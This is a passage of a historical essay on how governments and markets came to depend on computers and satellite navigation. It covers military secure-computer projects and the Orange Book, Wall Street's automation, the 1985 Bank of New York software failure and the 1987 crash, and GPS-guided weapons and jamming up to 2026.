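Even so, the early practical results were good. A tiger team failed to break into MITRE's kernel, although by Schell's argument that proves little. When engineers added the same checks to Multics, the system slowed by less than 1 per cent, and the Pentagon used this version with few complaints. It was not a true kernel, because its checks were scattered through the software, but it showed that the checks themselves took little computing time.

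### The air force stops paying

In August 1976 the air force ordered an end to the programme, and the work had stopped by September 1977. According to Schell, his team had completed $8 million of work and needed about $10 million more over four years to finish a full prototype. If Anderson's panel had meant its $8 million to cover the same work, the total cost would have been more than double the estimate.

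Schell listed the reasons that surfaced for the decision. Some officials expected industry to solve the problem without help. Others wanted to see examples of enemy agents caught breaking into computers. Nobody was clearly responsible for making sure a computer's internal controls worked, so no office had much to lose by letting the research lapse. MacKenzie and Pottinger add that air force leaders may have doubted whether one service should pay to solve a problem the whole department shared.

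The air force began trying to secure its computers before any publicly known loss, then gave up partly because it could not meet the demand for captured agents. Its early start doesn't fit the common reading of this history, in which governments repair a technology only after a loss. Schell replied to the demand that the Germans had trusted their Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War while the British were reading its messages, so an absence of known espionage is poor evidence of safety. The tiger-team results were a better reason to continue, because Schell's argument, though correct, could justify almost any spending against almost any imagined threat.

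### Grading computers from D to A1

Two years after the cut, Stephen Walker, an official in the Defense Secretary's office, tried instead to get manufacturers to build security into their ordinary products and to have a government centre grade the results. When he proposed putting the centre in a civilian standards bureau, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the president. The Defense Department formally established the centre inside the NSA in 1982.

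The centre's grading scheme was the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which everyone called the Orange Book. The department circulated a final draft in 1983 and issued the book in 1985. It had four divisions:

| Division | What a system had to provide |
|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection |
| C | Users choose who may share their files, and the system keeps a record of activity. Not suitable for users with different clearances |
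| B | The system labels data by classification and enforces the rules on everyone. Class B2 requires a formal model of the security policy, and B3 a convincing argument that the design fits it |
| A | Class A1, the only one in this division, requires a demonstration, partly by formal proof, that the design fits the model |

Even A1 did not require anyone to prove that the finished code matched the design. Planners had hoped for a class that did, but the work was too slow. On one project, highly trained specialists verified two to six lines of code per working day. The kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, had about 10,000 lines. At that pace, one specialist working 250 days a year would have needed 7 to 20 years to verify it, and the country probably had fewer than 200 such specialists.

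Computer scientists disagreed about whether a proof of the design alone was worthwhile. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had written one of the main theorem-proving programs, called such a proof a "travesty of mathematical proof", because the team that wrote the code might have little to do with the team that proved the design. Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics, thought that a correct program built to a bad design was useless, and that proofs were most valuable for exposing bad designs early. His argument is a persuasive reason to spend limited effort on the design, but several of the flaws in Multics had been in the implementation, and a proof of the design could have missed those.

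### Why the secure computers did not sell

SCOMP received its A1 rating in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5 per cent larger than for a B3 system. Honeywell gave up the formal proofs and aimed for B3.

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built a working secure product but never sold any. It conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. To stop anyone from planting trap doors, the developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. Full testing at customers' sites did not begin until late 1989. By then the intended VAX model was old, slow and expensive compared with DEC's newest machines, and the kernel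 did not support Ethernet, a common way of connecting computers. Most customers were also moving from time-sharing systems, the kind DEC had secured, to individual workstations.

Steven Lipner, the manager who cancelled it, had served on Anderson's panel in 1972 and knew the case for kernels well. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that shipping the product would have left DEC with an unprofitable line. DEC's developers also blamed export controls, which they expected to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The government had a reason to restrict exports, since foreign governments with secure computers would be harder to spy on, but the controls shrank the market it was trying to create.

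Government buyers shrank it further. An agency would invite bids for a system with strong security requirements, and then waive them or water them down. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the result as a vicious circle:

1. A manufacturer spends years designing a secure system, and the government's centre may spend years more evaluating it.
2. By the time the product has its rating, ordinary computers are faster and do more.
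3. Agencies waive the security requirement and buy ordinary computers.
4. The manufacturer has to recover its costs from a few sales, so it charges more, and even fewer agencies buy.

For example, a company that spent $30 million on development would have to recover $1 million from each machine if it sold 30, but only $10,000 if it sold 3,000. Peters's estimate of 10 per cent was wrong largely for this reason. The extra checking added little running time, but he had not allowed for slow proofs, slow evaluation or very low sales.

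A buyer with a firm enough need could break the circle. Blacker, a set of devices to protect the Defense Data Network, earned an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Its developers were building for one military network and did not have to sell to the general market.

### The turn to commercial products

By the mid-1990s the Department of Defense had more than two million computers and 10,000 local networks. The makers of kernels, with sales in the dozens, could have equipped only a tiny fraction of them. The Cold War had also ended and budgets had shrunk, so the department looked for commercial off-the-shelf products, the same ones sold to everyone else.

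In June 1994 the Defense Secretary, William Perry, made this preference official. His memorandum directed the armed services to use commercial and performance standards, and to impose military specifications only as a last resort and with a waiver. It covered purchasing in general, not just computer security, but it meant that offices that wanted military specifications now had to justify them.

The department had strong reasons to buy commercial products, which were cheaper and newer and worked with the software that other organisations used. Where everyone on a system held the same clearance, the department could still rely on guards and protected lines, as Ware's task force had said in 1970. The kernel's rules kept secrets from people who shared one large computer, a problem that was becoming less common. The department now had networks of small computers, where it was often unclear how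 to apply those rules. Even a perfect kernel would not have prevented faults like the one in the Patriot's clock.

This meant that the department accepted a much lower standard of protection. Anderson had listed off-the-shelf hardware and software among the air force's security problems in 1972. Companies designed these products for commercial customers, who still did not expect to face a foreign intelligence service. Few of these customers wanted more than the functions of Division C. Banks, for example, cared more about stopping people from altering records than about stopping them from reading secrets, and had no use for military clearances.

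Microsoft's Windows NT, which the armed forces were using more and more, had a rating of C2, within Division C. In the summer of 1996 that rating applied only if the computer had no network connection and its floppy disk drives were disabled. The rating therefore did not cover Windows NT in any office that connected it to one of the department's 10,000 local networks. That might be a reasonable risk for a clerk's computer in a guarded building, but it was much harder to justify for a command system, which has to exchange data with other machines and which a capable enemy has good reason to attack.

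## 1968 to 1991: Exchanges and clearing banks automate

While the air force was looking for a computer it could trust with secrets, Wall Street was failing to keep up with its paperwork. Between 1967 and 1970, brokers sold more shares than their clerks could deliver, and many firms got into financial trouble. Exchanges and banks then automated, largely because manual methods had failed. Their worst computer problems in the 1980s came from faults and overload, not attacks.

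### The paperwork crisis

An investor who sold shares in the 1960s had to hand over a paper certificate, which his broker had to deliver to the buyer's broker within a few days. Brokers called a late delivery a fail. Time's *Speeding It Up* explains that fails generally happened because a broker could not get the certificate in time, even after the exchange extended the deadline from four days to five in early 1968.

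Average daily trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 4.89 million shares in 1964 to 14.9 million in 1968, according to the SEC Historical Society. The 1968 figure may be a little high. *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, a history by DTCC, the company that now keeps most American share records, gives 2.93 billion shares for the whole of 1968, or about 12 or 13 million a day. Clerks therefore had roughly two and a half to three times as many shares to process as four years earlier.

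Clerks worked seven-day weeks, and firms hired third shifts. In January 1968 the exchange shortened its trading day so they could catch up. A committee of industry leaders soon reported that fails had dropped substantially, but trading had also slowed by about a quarter, so the shorter hours may not account for the whole decline.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1971) later found that brokers' back offices had been unprepared for the growth in sales, and that this led to massive numbers of fails. The New York Stock Exchange (1971) told Congress that a "crushing burden of paperwork" came first, followed by a squeeze on income that brought disaster to many firms. The exchange's own penalties added to the squeeze. According to Time's *Blue Days for Brokers*, it made brokers set aside capital against late deliveries, and some had to borrow that capital. At one Philadelphia firm,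 interest payments took 13 per cent of gross revenue in the first half of 1969.

The SEC Historical Society blames the crisis mainly on a lack of automation. Brokers charged fixed commissions, so they faced little competition on price and had less reason than other companies to buy computers.

Paper securities were also easy to steal. Anyone holding a bearer bond, a common form of government debt, could usually sell it, and thefts made insurers reluctant to cover dealers who kept large stocks of these bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York describes this as an "insurance crisis" that could have made Treasury securities harder to trade. The crisis hastened the move to computer records, which the Federal Reserve and the Treasury already wanted because they were cheaper and safer. Kenneth Garbade, a historian of the Treasury market at the New York Fed, concludes that the prospect of greater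 efficiency may not be enough for rapid change when many firms have to act together.

### Certificates stay in the vault

In 1968 the New York exchange opened its Central Certificate Service. Brokers deposited their certificates in a vault, and when one broker sold shares to another, a computer debited the seller's account and credited the buyer's. Time's *The Paperwork Predicament* reports that certificates held in brokers' names accounted for 75 per cent of the exchange's trading, so the service could eliminate most certificate deliveries once it covered every stock.

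Politicians pushed the industry to go further. William Jaenike, a former chairman of the Depository Trust Company, recalls that at the start of 1970 Congress was threatening to put this work under federal control. Leading banks and brokers distrusted one another but agreed to form a joint committee. The certificate service became a separate company under the Depository Trust name in 1973.

Computers also changed how people found prices and sent orders. In 1971, Nasdaq began displaying dealers' prices on screens for shares traded by telephone outside the exchanges, but customers still had to telephone to trade. The SEC had suggested a similar system in 1963, before the paperwork crisis strengthened the case for one. In 1976, the New York Stock Exchange introduced DOT, a system that carried orders electronically from brokers' offices to the trading floor.

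In 1975 Congress told the SEC to help build a national market system that would connect the separate markets through computers and communication lines. The same year the SEC abolished fixed commissions, which Financial History (2025) says had come under mounting pressure as institutions such as pension funds traded more. Brokers now had to compete on price, which gave them a strong reason to replace clerks with machines. The government had made automation national policy, though it did not buy the exchanges' computers.

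Going back to manual processing soon became unrealistic. About 800 unionised clerks moved with the certificate service when it left the exchange. DTCC recounts that in 1985 more than 300 clerks and messengers faced possible replacement by automation. The exchange would not guarantee their jobs, and there was talk of a strike. By 1990 American stock markets were handling about 83 billion shares a year, when clerks in 1968 had been unable to cope with a small fraction of that.

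### The Bank of New York runs out of numbers

In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in Treasury securities for the major Wall Street brokers. Ennis and Price (2015), in *Discount Window Lending*, explain how this worked:

1. The seller's side sent the securities to the bank over the Federal Reserve's Fedwire system.
2. The Federal Reserve immediately took the payment for them out of the bank's account.
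3. The bank sent the securities on to the buyer's side, and the Federal Reserve put the buyer's money into the bank's account.

The bank was often overdrawn between the second and third steps, though usually not for long.

On Wednesday 20 November the bank processed a record number of transfers, and some recently installed software reached its limit. According to *Moths to the Flame*, one part of the system stored incoming transactions until the rest could deal with them, using a counter to choose where to store each one. When the counter reached its highest number, it started again from zero, so new records overwrote old ones that the bank had not yet processed. Other parts of the software could count into the billions, so they did not reset at the same point.

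Ennis and Price put the limit at 32,000 transactions, while *Moths to the Flame* puts it at about 65,000. Both figures fit a counter with 16 binary digits:

2^16 = 65,536 possible numbers

2^15 = 32,768, if one digit shows whether the number is positive or negative

Accounts also differ on whether the counter numbered transactions or separate issues of securities. Either way, the programmers had given a number too few digits for the work the machine would later do, a mistake similar to the one in the Patriot's clock.

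The bank could no longer tell the Federal Reserve where to send the securities it was receiving. Payments kept leaving its account, and almost nothing came in:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early on 21 November | The bank tells the New York Fed it is still finishing Wednesday's work |
| About 11:30 a.m. | The New York Fed learns of a software problem, but not that it has stopped deliveries |
| 2:15 p.m. | The overdraft exceeds $20 billion |
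| 8:30 p.m. | The overdraft is nearly $30 billion, and the bank is completing only a trickle of trades |
| 2:15 a.m. on 22 November | Fedwire closes for payments after extended hours, and the New York Fed lends the bank $22.6 billion |

The loan equalled 150 per cent of the bank's assets. Even with the loan, the bank had miscalculated its position and was overdrawn by another $1 billion. The trouble resumed in the morning, and the New York Fed stopped accepting securities for the bank for about an hour and a half. When other traders found out, some became less willing to transfer securities to one another. The bank repaired its system and repaid the money later that day.

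At the 7.5 per cent rate the bank paid, one night's interest was about:

$22,600,000,000 × 0.075 ÷ 365 ≈ $4.6 million

The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’* gives a figure of $5 million. A penalty rate on the extra $1 billion may explain some of the difference.

Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended the loan to Congress. He argued that if the New York Fed had refused to pay for the incoming securities, other traders would have run short of cash and other banks would have become overdrawn (Volcker, 1985). He accepted that computers could fail, but said that the scale and speed of transactions left no other way to work and that making a system completely reliable would cost too much.

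His defence is persuasive for that night, since the loan was fully secured and the alternative was a wider failure. But the loan also gave banks less reason to pay for testing and spare equipment. Ennis and Price point out that its rate was below what banks were charging one another. Volcker said that other transactions happened to cancel out this benefit, and suggested a penalty rate for future cases. In May 1986 the Federal Reserve announced its *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986), which covered borrowing after computer breakdowns.

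Ennis and Price also question whether the Federal Reserve needed to step in. Everyone in the clearing system had contracts with other members, so brokers could have demanded a safer bank or moved their business. But a broker could hardly have inspected the bank's counters, and it had few alternatives because there were only four main clearing institutions.

Officials had some general warning of trouble. GAO's *Control Improvements Needed in Accounting for Treasury Securities* (1984) had criticised controls at the New York Fed, and in May 1985 the Federal Reserve had issued a policy to reduce banks' daytime overdrafts. Neither warning concerned the Bank of New York's new software, so the flaw was not a known vulnerability in the sense used here. The bank did not fix the flaw until after the failure, but it lost only a few million dollars and the markets continued to work.

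### Selling that feeds on itself

Computers also made it practical to trade hundreds of different shares at once. In program trading, a computer sends large or linked orders to a market under preset rules. Two kinds mattered in 1987, and both involved index futures, contracts whose value follows the price of a group of shares.

Index arbitrage profits from a price gap between two markets. If a group of shares costs $300 in New York and the matching future costs $297 in Chicago, a trader can sell the shares, buy the future and make about $3 before costs. These trades push the two prices together and carry selling pressure from Chicago to New York.

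Portfolio insurance was a trading rule that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. No insurer promised to pay if it failed. As prices fell, the fund sold more, in amounts calculated by a computer model. It usually sold futures because they were cheaper and faster to trade than shares. One small fund selling this way barely affects prices, but many large funds selling together can push prices down enough to trigger more sales.

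Suppose funds following such a rule sell $1 billion for every 1 per cent that prices fall, and every $1 billion of sales pushes prices down another 0.5 per cent. Bad news then causes a 4 per cent fall:

| Round | Fall in prices | Sales it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $4 billion |
| 2 | 2% | $2 billion |
| 3 | 1% | $1 billion |
| 4 | 0.5% | $0.5 billion |
| All later rounds | 0.5% | $0.5 billion |
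| Total | 8% | $8 billion |

The general formula, which adds the percentages for simplicity, is:

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − *k*)

Here *k* is the further percentage fall that each 1 per cent fall causes. With *k* at 0.5, the selling doubles the original loss. If buyers become scarce and *k* rises to 0.9, the same bad news causes a 40 per cent fall. If *k* reaches 1 or more, the selling continues until new buyers arrive or the funds have nothing left to sell. A fund that planned to sell on the way down was therefore relying on other people to buy, and it could not know how many would.

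### The crash of 19 October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Investors traded about 604 million shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The previous record, set the Friday before, was about 338 million.

The order-routing systems could not handle this. Orders reached the New York floor through DOT faster than the printers could print them, so investors were unsure whether they had bought or sold, and at what price. WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation* says the presidential inquiry into the crash repeatedly described overloaded systems, trading halts and unanswered telephones keeping people out of the markets and worsening the fall.

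Nicholas Brady, a former senator, led that inquiry. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) reported in January after two months of work. It treated the markets for shares, options and futures as one market, so trouble in Chicago was also trouble in New York. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the task force found that portfolio insurance made the crash more severe both directly and indirectly. The indirect effect arises because traders who expect the funds to sell have a reason to sell first.

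The SEC's staff were more cautious, concluding that no single factor, whether economic, structural or psychological, explained the size and breadth of the fall. GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988) likewise attributed the crash to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. Joseph Grundfest, an SEC commissioner, compiled a bibliography of the competing studies. In *October 19* (1988), he repeated a comparison of the studies to *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, but suggested that a film about a blind swordsman might be a better comparison.

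During the crash, index futures mostly traded below the price of the shares, which seemed to give arbitrage traders a reason to sell shares. *Final Report* (1988), by a committee that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange appointed, argues that much of the gap at the opening was an illusion, because an index uses the last recorded price of each share. Suppose all shares have lost 10 per cent of their value over the weekend, but only half of them by value have started trading on Monday. The index will show a fall of 5 per cent, because the other half are still counted at Friday's prices. Futures that have already fallen 10 per cent will then look about 5 per cent too cheap.

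The Chicago exchange sold futures, so it had a motive to defend them. Still, the committee cited a similar calculation by the federal futures regulator, and the late New York openings did happen. If the committee was right, traders who acted on the gap were partly responding to old data, and slow reporting caused some of the selling, in addition to the selling rules.

Computers probably did not cause the crash on their own. Share prices also fell steeply in countries that had little program trading. In October 1929 the Dow fell by about 13 per cent one day and 12 per cent the next, without any computers. Portfolio insurance was an investment strategy that a clerk with a calculator could have followed, though more slowly and on a smaller scale. The overloaded systems delayed sellers as well as buyers, so their effects were mixed.

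The evidence better supports the narrower claim that something other than computers probably started the fall, but that automated selling made it worse and the failure of the order systems added to the confusion. Nobody has shown how many of the 508 points were due to each, which would require knowing what investors would have done if the systems had kept up.

### Circuit breakers

Brady's task force wanted a single agency to oversee the linked markets. It also called for circuit breakers, rules that halt or slow trading when prices move beyond a set limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reports that Wall Street traders generally thought the proposals were too radical. Congress did not create the agency.

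The circuit breakers had more success. In October 1988 the SEC approved rules to halt trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those limits equalled falls of about 11 and 18 per cent from the Dow's level just before the crash, so the market would have passed both on 19 October 1987. A halt gives people time to find out which orders have gone through, update prices and look for buyers. It also prevents people who urgently need to sell from doing so, and traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Christopher Culp, an analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, argued that the task force's proposals would backfire.

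The New York exchange also improved its systems so it could handle 600 million shares in a day without serious delays. That was almost exactly the volume of the crash, so the exchange had little spare capacity for a busier day.

### Reviews that exchanges could decline

After the crash, the SEC began to supervise the exchanges' computers more closely. The SEC's *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (1989) set out its Automation Review Policy, which asked exchanges to voluntarily assess their systems' capacity and vulnerabilities. The SEC's *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations (II)* (1991) added independent reviews, annual reports and notice of important changes. The SEC's inspector general later noted that these were policy statements that relied on cooperation, not rules. They remained policy statements until the SEC replaced them with Regulation SCI in the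 2010s.

Congress's technology advisers were more openly worried. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990) urged lawmakers to re-examine how they regulated the markets. The Federation of American Scientists' *OTA on Financial Services Industry* (2008) says that computer-assisted strategies can cause short-term swings in prices and "spread selling or buying pressure from one market to others." According to WatersTechnology's *OTA's Draft Report On Market Technology Condemned By Irate Exchange Officials*, an advisory panel attacked an earlier draft of the office's report for factual errors, poor balance and harsh language, and the office agreed to revise it. Some panel members ran the exchanges under discussion, so they had expert knowledge but also a reason to object.

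GAO's *Tighter Computer Security* (1990) found no reports of hacking or viruses at the New York and American exchanges or at the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran Nasdaq. It judged the risk of a successful outside attack to be fairly low, but found weak controls on insiders. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Security at Stock Exchanges Called Vulnerable* quoted GAO's warning that sabotage "could literally bring securities trading to a halt."

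The following year GAO returned to those three markets and added three regional exchanges. Together the six handled more than 98 per cent of American stock trading. GAO's *Computer Security Controls at Five Stock Exchanges Need Strengthening* (1991) lists 68 weaknesses:

| Market | Weaknesses | Included in GAO's 1990 review? |
|---|---|---|
| National Association of Securities Dealers | 0 | Yes |
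| New York | 3 | Yes |
| American | 5 | Yes |
| Pacific | 18 | No |
| Philadelphia | 18 | No |
| Midwest | 24 | No |

Some of the weaknesses were ordinary. One exchange kept combustible materials in and beside its computer centre. Another had linked personal computers with floppy disk drives to a critical system, which made it easier to introduce a virus. Two monitored their data lines with equipment that could also alter the data. Three had no backup computer centre, and four had no written plan for restoring critical systems or the trading floor after an emergency.

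The three markets that GAO had reviewed before had 8 weaknesses in total, while the three it was reviewing for the first time had 60. GAO said the previously reviewed markets had made improvements since its earlier report, so inspection probably led to some repairs before anyone attacked. The comparison is rough because the New York and American exchanges were also larger and shared a technology company. The totals also do not measure severity, and GAO reviewed controls without trying to break in.

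Midwest's total may even be too low, because the exchange withheld information GAO needed to fully assess Midwest's communications and systems software, saying the details were commercial secrets. GAO had no power to close an exchange that refused, so it asked the SEC to make sure Midwest commissioned an independent review.

Officials at the five exchanges said they were correcting the weaknesses, though some feared that certain repairs would cost too much. SEC staff replied that the Automation Review Policy already covered GAO's recommendations. But that policy was voluntary, and GAO had reported in April 1991 that the SEC lacked the technical skills to assess the exchanges' controls.

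## 1991 to 2026: Weapons guided by satellite signals

The Gulf War of 1991 gave the US armed forces a strong reason to buy bombs that steer by the Global Positioning System (GPS), a group of navigation satellites that the US military operates. These bombs are fairly cheap and accurate, and they work through cloud. But they rely on a radio signal so faint that an enemy can jam it. In the 1990s, military engineers were already working on a signal that would be harder to jam.

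### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite carries a very accurate clock and constantly broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver uses these broadcasts as follows:

1. It notes when a signal arrives and subtracts the time at which the satellite sent it.
2. It multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get the distance. A signal that took 0.07 seconds has travelled about 21,000 kilometres.
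3. One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. Three spheres generally meet at two points, and one of these is usually far out in space.
4. The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which makes every distance wrong by the same amount. A fourth satellite allows it to calculate the clock error too.

For each satellite *i*, the receiver solves:

measured distance*ᵢ* = √[(x − x*ᵢ*)² + (y − y*ᵢ*)² + (z − z*ᵢ*)²] + c × e

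Here x, y and z are the receiver's position, x*ᵢ*, y*ᵢ* and z*ᵢ* are the satellite's, c is the speed of light and e is the clock error. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites. A timing error of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres to a distance.

Each satellite orbits about 20,000 kilometres up, runs on solar power and spreads its signal over more than a third of the planet. The signal that reaches the ground is hundreds of times weaker than the faintest one a standard 1990s mobile phone had to be able to pick up. A receiver can find it only because the signal's pattern is known in advance.

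An enemy can jam a satellite signal by covering it with noise, or spoof it by imitating it with false data. Encryption makes a military signal very hard to spoof, but doesn't make it stronger, so an enemy can still jam it.

### Why the armed forces wanted it

American aircraft dropped about 250,000 munitions in the Gulf War, about 210,000 of them unguided. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The JDAM Revolution*, results in the first two weeks fell far below projections, partly from bad weather and partly from poor aim. Laser-guided bombs were much more accurate, but someone had to keep a laser pointed at the target until the bomb hit, and cloud, smoke or dust could block the beam.

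The services wanted a cheap kit that would turn their existing bombs into guided ones. The Department of Defense approved the joint requirement in April 1993, which led to the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM). The kit adds a new tail with a GPS receiver and inertial instruments, and strakes for lift and stability. The U.S. Navy gives its cost as about $24,164.

Engineers describe accuracy by the radius within which half of all weapons land, known as the circular error probable. The US Air Force, which Kyiv Post quotes, gives JDAM a radius of 5 metres or less with GPS and 30 metres or less without it. If misses scatter equally in all directions, the chance of landing within a distance r of the target is:

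chance = 1 − 0.5^((r ÷ radius)²)

If a bomb must land within 10 metres of its target, this gives the following results. The figures for unguided and laser-guided bombs are rough, since they vary with the model, the aircraft and the height of release.

| Weapon | Approximate cost | Half land within | Chance of landing within 10 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided bomb from medium height | A few thousand dollars | 60 metres | 2% |
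| Laser-guided bomb in clear air | Tens of thousands of dollars | A few metres | Over 90% |
| JDAM with GPS | $24,000, plus the bomb | 5 metres | 94% |
| JDAM without GPS | The same | 30 metres | 7% |

An air force would need about 50 unguided bombs, on average, to achieve the same effect as one JDAM. The extra flights would use more fuel and put more crews at risk, and each stray bomb might kill civilians. The JDAM's main advantage over laser guidance was that it worked in bad weather.

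### The fallback and its limits

When a JDAM loses the satellite signal, it steers by its inertial instruments alone. A Minuteman missile does this for its whole powered flight, but with far more expensive instruments. The bomb has to start from the position and velocity that the aircraft passes to it, and any error grows as it falls. In simplified form:

position error ≈ starting error + (velocity error × time) + ½ × (acceleration error × time²)

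The Air Force's figure of 30 metres applies to flights of up to 100 seconds after a good handover from the aircraft. Over 100 seconds, a velocity error of 0.3 metres per second would by itself put the weapon 30 metres off, as would an accelerometer that read 0.006 metres per second per second too high. If the flight lasted twice as long, the velocity error would put the weapon 60 metres off, and the accelerometer error would put it 120 metres off.

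With the fallback, therefore, a bomb still lands near its target but loses most of its precision. A 2,000-pound bomb that lands 30 metres from a lightly built target may still destroy it. An artillery shell carries much less explosive, so it has to land closer.

### What officials knew by 2001

By the late 1990s military engineers had invented M-code, a GPS signal that is harder to jam and spoof, so they must have thought the existing signals were not good enough.

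Civilian officials also had doubts about relying on GPS. In May 1998 a presidential directive told the Department of Transportation to study how far American transport depended on it. The department's research centre, the Volpe Center, completed the *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001) in August. The study found that several kinds of disruption could affect aircraft, ships, railways and road systems. It recommended independent backups or alternative procedures wherever a failure could endanger lives. Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001) reports that government security concerns delayed publication for many months, until 10 September 2001.

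The study identified one system, its weakness and a remedy, whereas the CIA director's warning of 1998 had been broad. But the study concerned civil transport, and American bombers had already used JDAMs in Kosovo in 1999, so it could hardly have changed the decision to buy them.

The department accepted the recommendations, but the work was still unfinished a quarter-century later. In July 2026, Defense Daily's *House NDAA Would Require White House To Create GPS Modernization Plan* reported that a House bill was meant to speed up work on an alternative to GPS that Congress had ordered nearly eight years earlier. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* says the GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration could investigate interference only after someone reported it, although equipment exists that can detect it in real time.

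AVweb also reports that an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico in May 2026, killing four people, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crew had reported losing GPS, but investigators have not determined the cause of the crash.

### M-code waits for its receivers

To use M-code fully, the military needs satellites to broadcast it, a ground system to control it and receivers in its vehicles and weapons. In 2005, the Air Force launched a satellite that could broadcast M-code, according to GAO, but the ground system and receivers fell years behind.

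In 2010 the Air Force hired Raytheon to build a new GPS ground system, called OCX, for delivery by early 2016. In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported in *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* that full M-code had still not reached the field, and that the delays "put U.S. warfighters and allies at risk". The Space Force, which now runs GPS, cancelled OCX in April 2026 after its cost had reached about $6.27 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force cancels contract with RTX for next-gen ground segment* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system citing insurmountable challenges* (2026) puts the earlier estimate at $3.7 billion.

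The military still had M-code after the cancellation because the older ground system, in use since 2007, had received an upgrade that provides M-code's core functions. The Space Force is now paying Lockheed Martin to improve that system further. The next satellites will be able to concentrate a stronger M-code signal on one region, which would address the signal's weakness. The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX* says the first of these satellites should launch in 2028, and that GAO wants ground control ready by early 2027.

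Receivers may take much longer. GAO has estimated that the services could need up to a million of them for about 700 types of weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2026). GAO reported in October 2026 that the Army and Navy were fitting M-code receivers to ground vehicles, ships and Army aircraft, according to a summary in The Vanguard USA, *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented*. Other aircraft programmes kept having problems, and some aircraft and ground vehicles may not be fully equipped until the 2040s or later.

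GAO also expects some bombs and missiles to get M-code before the aircraft and ships that launch them. This could cause problems because the launcher usually passes position data to the weapon.

An enemy with enough power could still jam even a complete M-code system, because a stronger and better-protected signal only raises the power needed. The RNT Foundation (2024), in *GAO*, called such a system only a marginal improvement that Russia or China could easily overcome. This is weak evidence about how well M-code would work, because the foundation campaigns for alternatives to GPS and gave no measurements.

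### What happened to Excalibur in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine used American satellite-guided weapons against an army that had invested in jamming for years. One was Excalibur, a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS and inertial instruments. After tests in Arizona in 2014, DOT&E had rated a version of it effective and estimated its reliability, meaning how often it works as designed, at 97 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how often the shell would hit a target under enemy jamming.

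Published accounts agree that Excalibur's hit rate fell to about 6 per cent, but disagree on how high it started and how quickly it fell. In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told a House subcommittee that the rate dropped from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks. He credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation.

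The Ukrainian military's study found a slower decline. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, says the study covered nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August. The study is confidential, but people familiar with the research showed it to the New York Times, according to that newspaper's article as carried by The Japan Times (2024).

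These numbers are inexact. A Washington Post article in the Sun Journal reports that the researchers relied on direct visual observation. They cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and that many of the impacts went unobserved. The reported cost of each hit rose by a factor of just over six, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, while the hit rate fell by a factor of nine. Both figures can't be right unless the price of a shell or the definition of a hit changed.

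Jamming was probably the main cause of the decline, but it may not have been the only one. Kyiv Post suggests that crews may have skipped some of the demanding calculations the shell requires or received inaccurate target coordinates. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and nobody has publicly explained why.

By late 2023 the United States had stopped sending Excalibur shells to Ukraine. Ukrainian crews had already mostly abandoned them, partly because ordinary shells were easier to use.

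### Other weapons did better

The same Ukrainian assessments, and officials who spoke to the Washington Post, described very different results for other weapons:

| Weapon | How it steers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| JDAM bomb | GPS and inertial instruments | Hit rate fell within weeks of its introduction in February 2023, but was above 60% for much of the year |
| Rockets from HIMARS launchers | GPS and inertial instruments | Still useful, but jamming could cause misses of 15 metres or more |
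| GBU-39 small bomb, dropped from aircraft | GPS and inertial instruments | Nearly 90% hit |
| GLSDB, a GBU-39 adapted for ground launch | GPS and inertial instruments | Ineffective |
| Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile | GPS and two other systems, one of which matches terrain to a map | Less affected by jamming, though Russian air defences shot some down |

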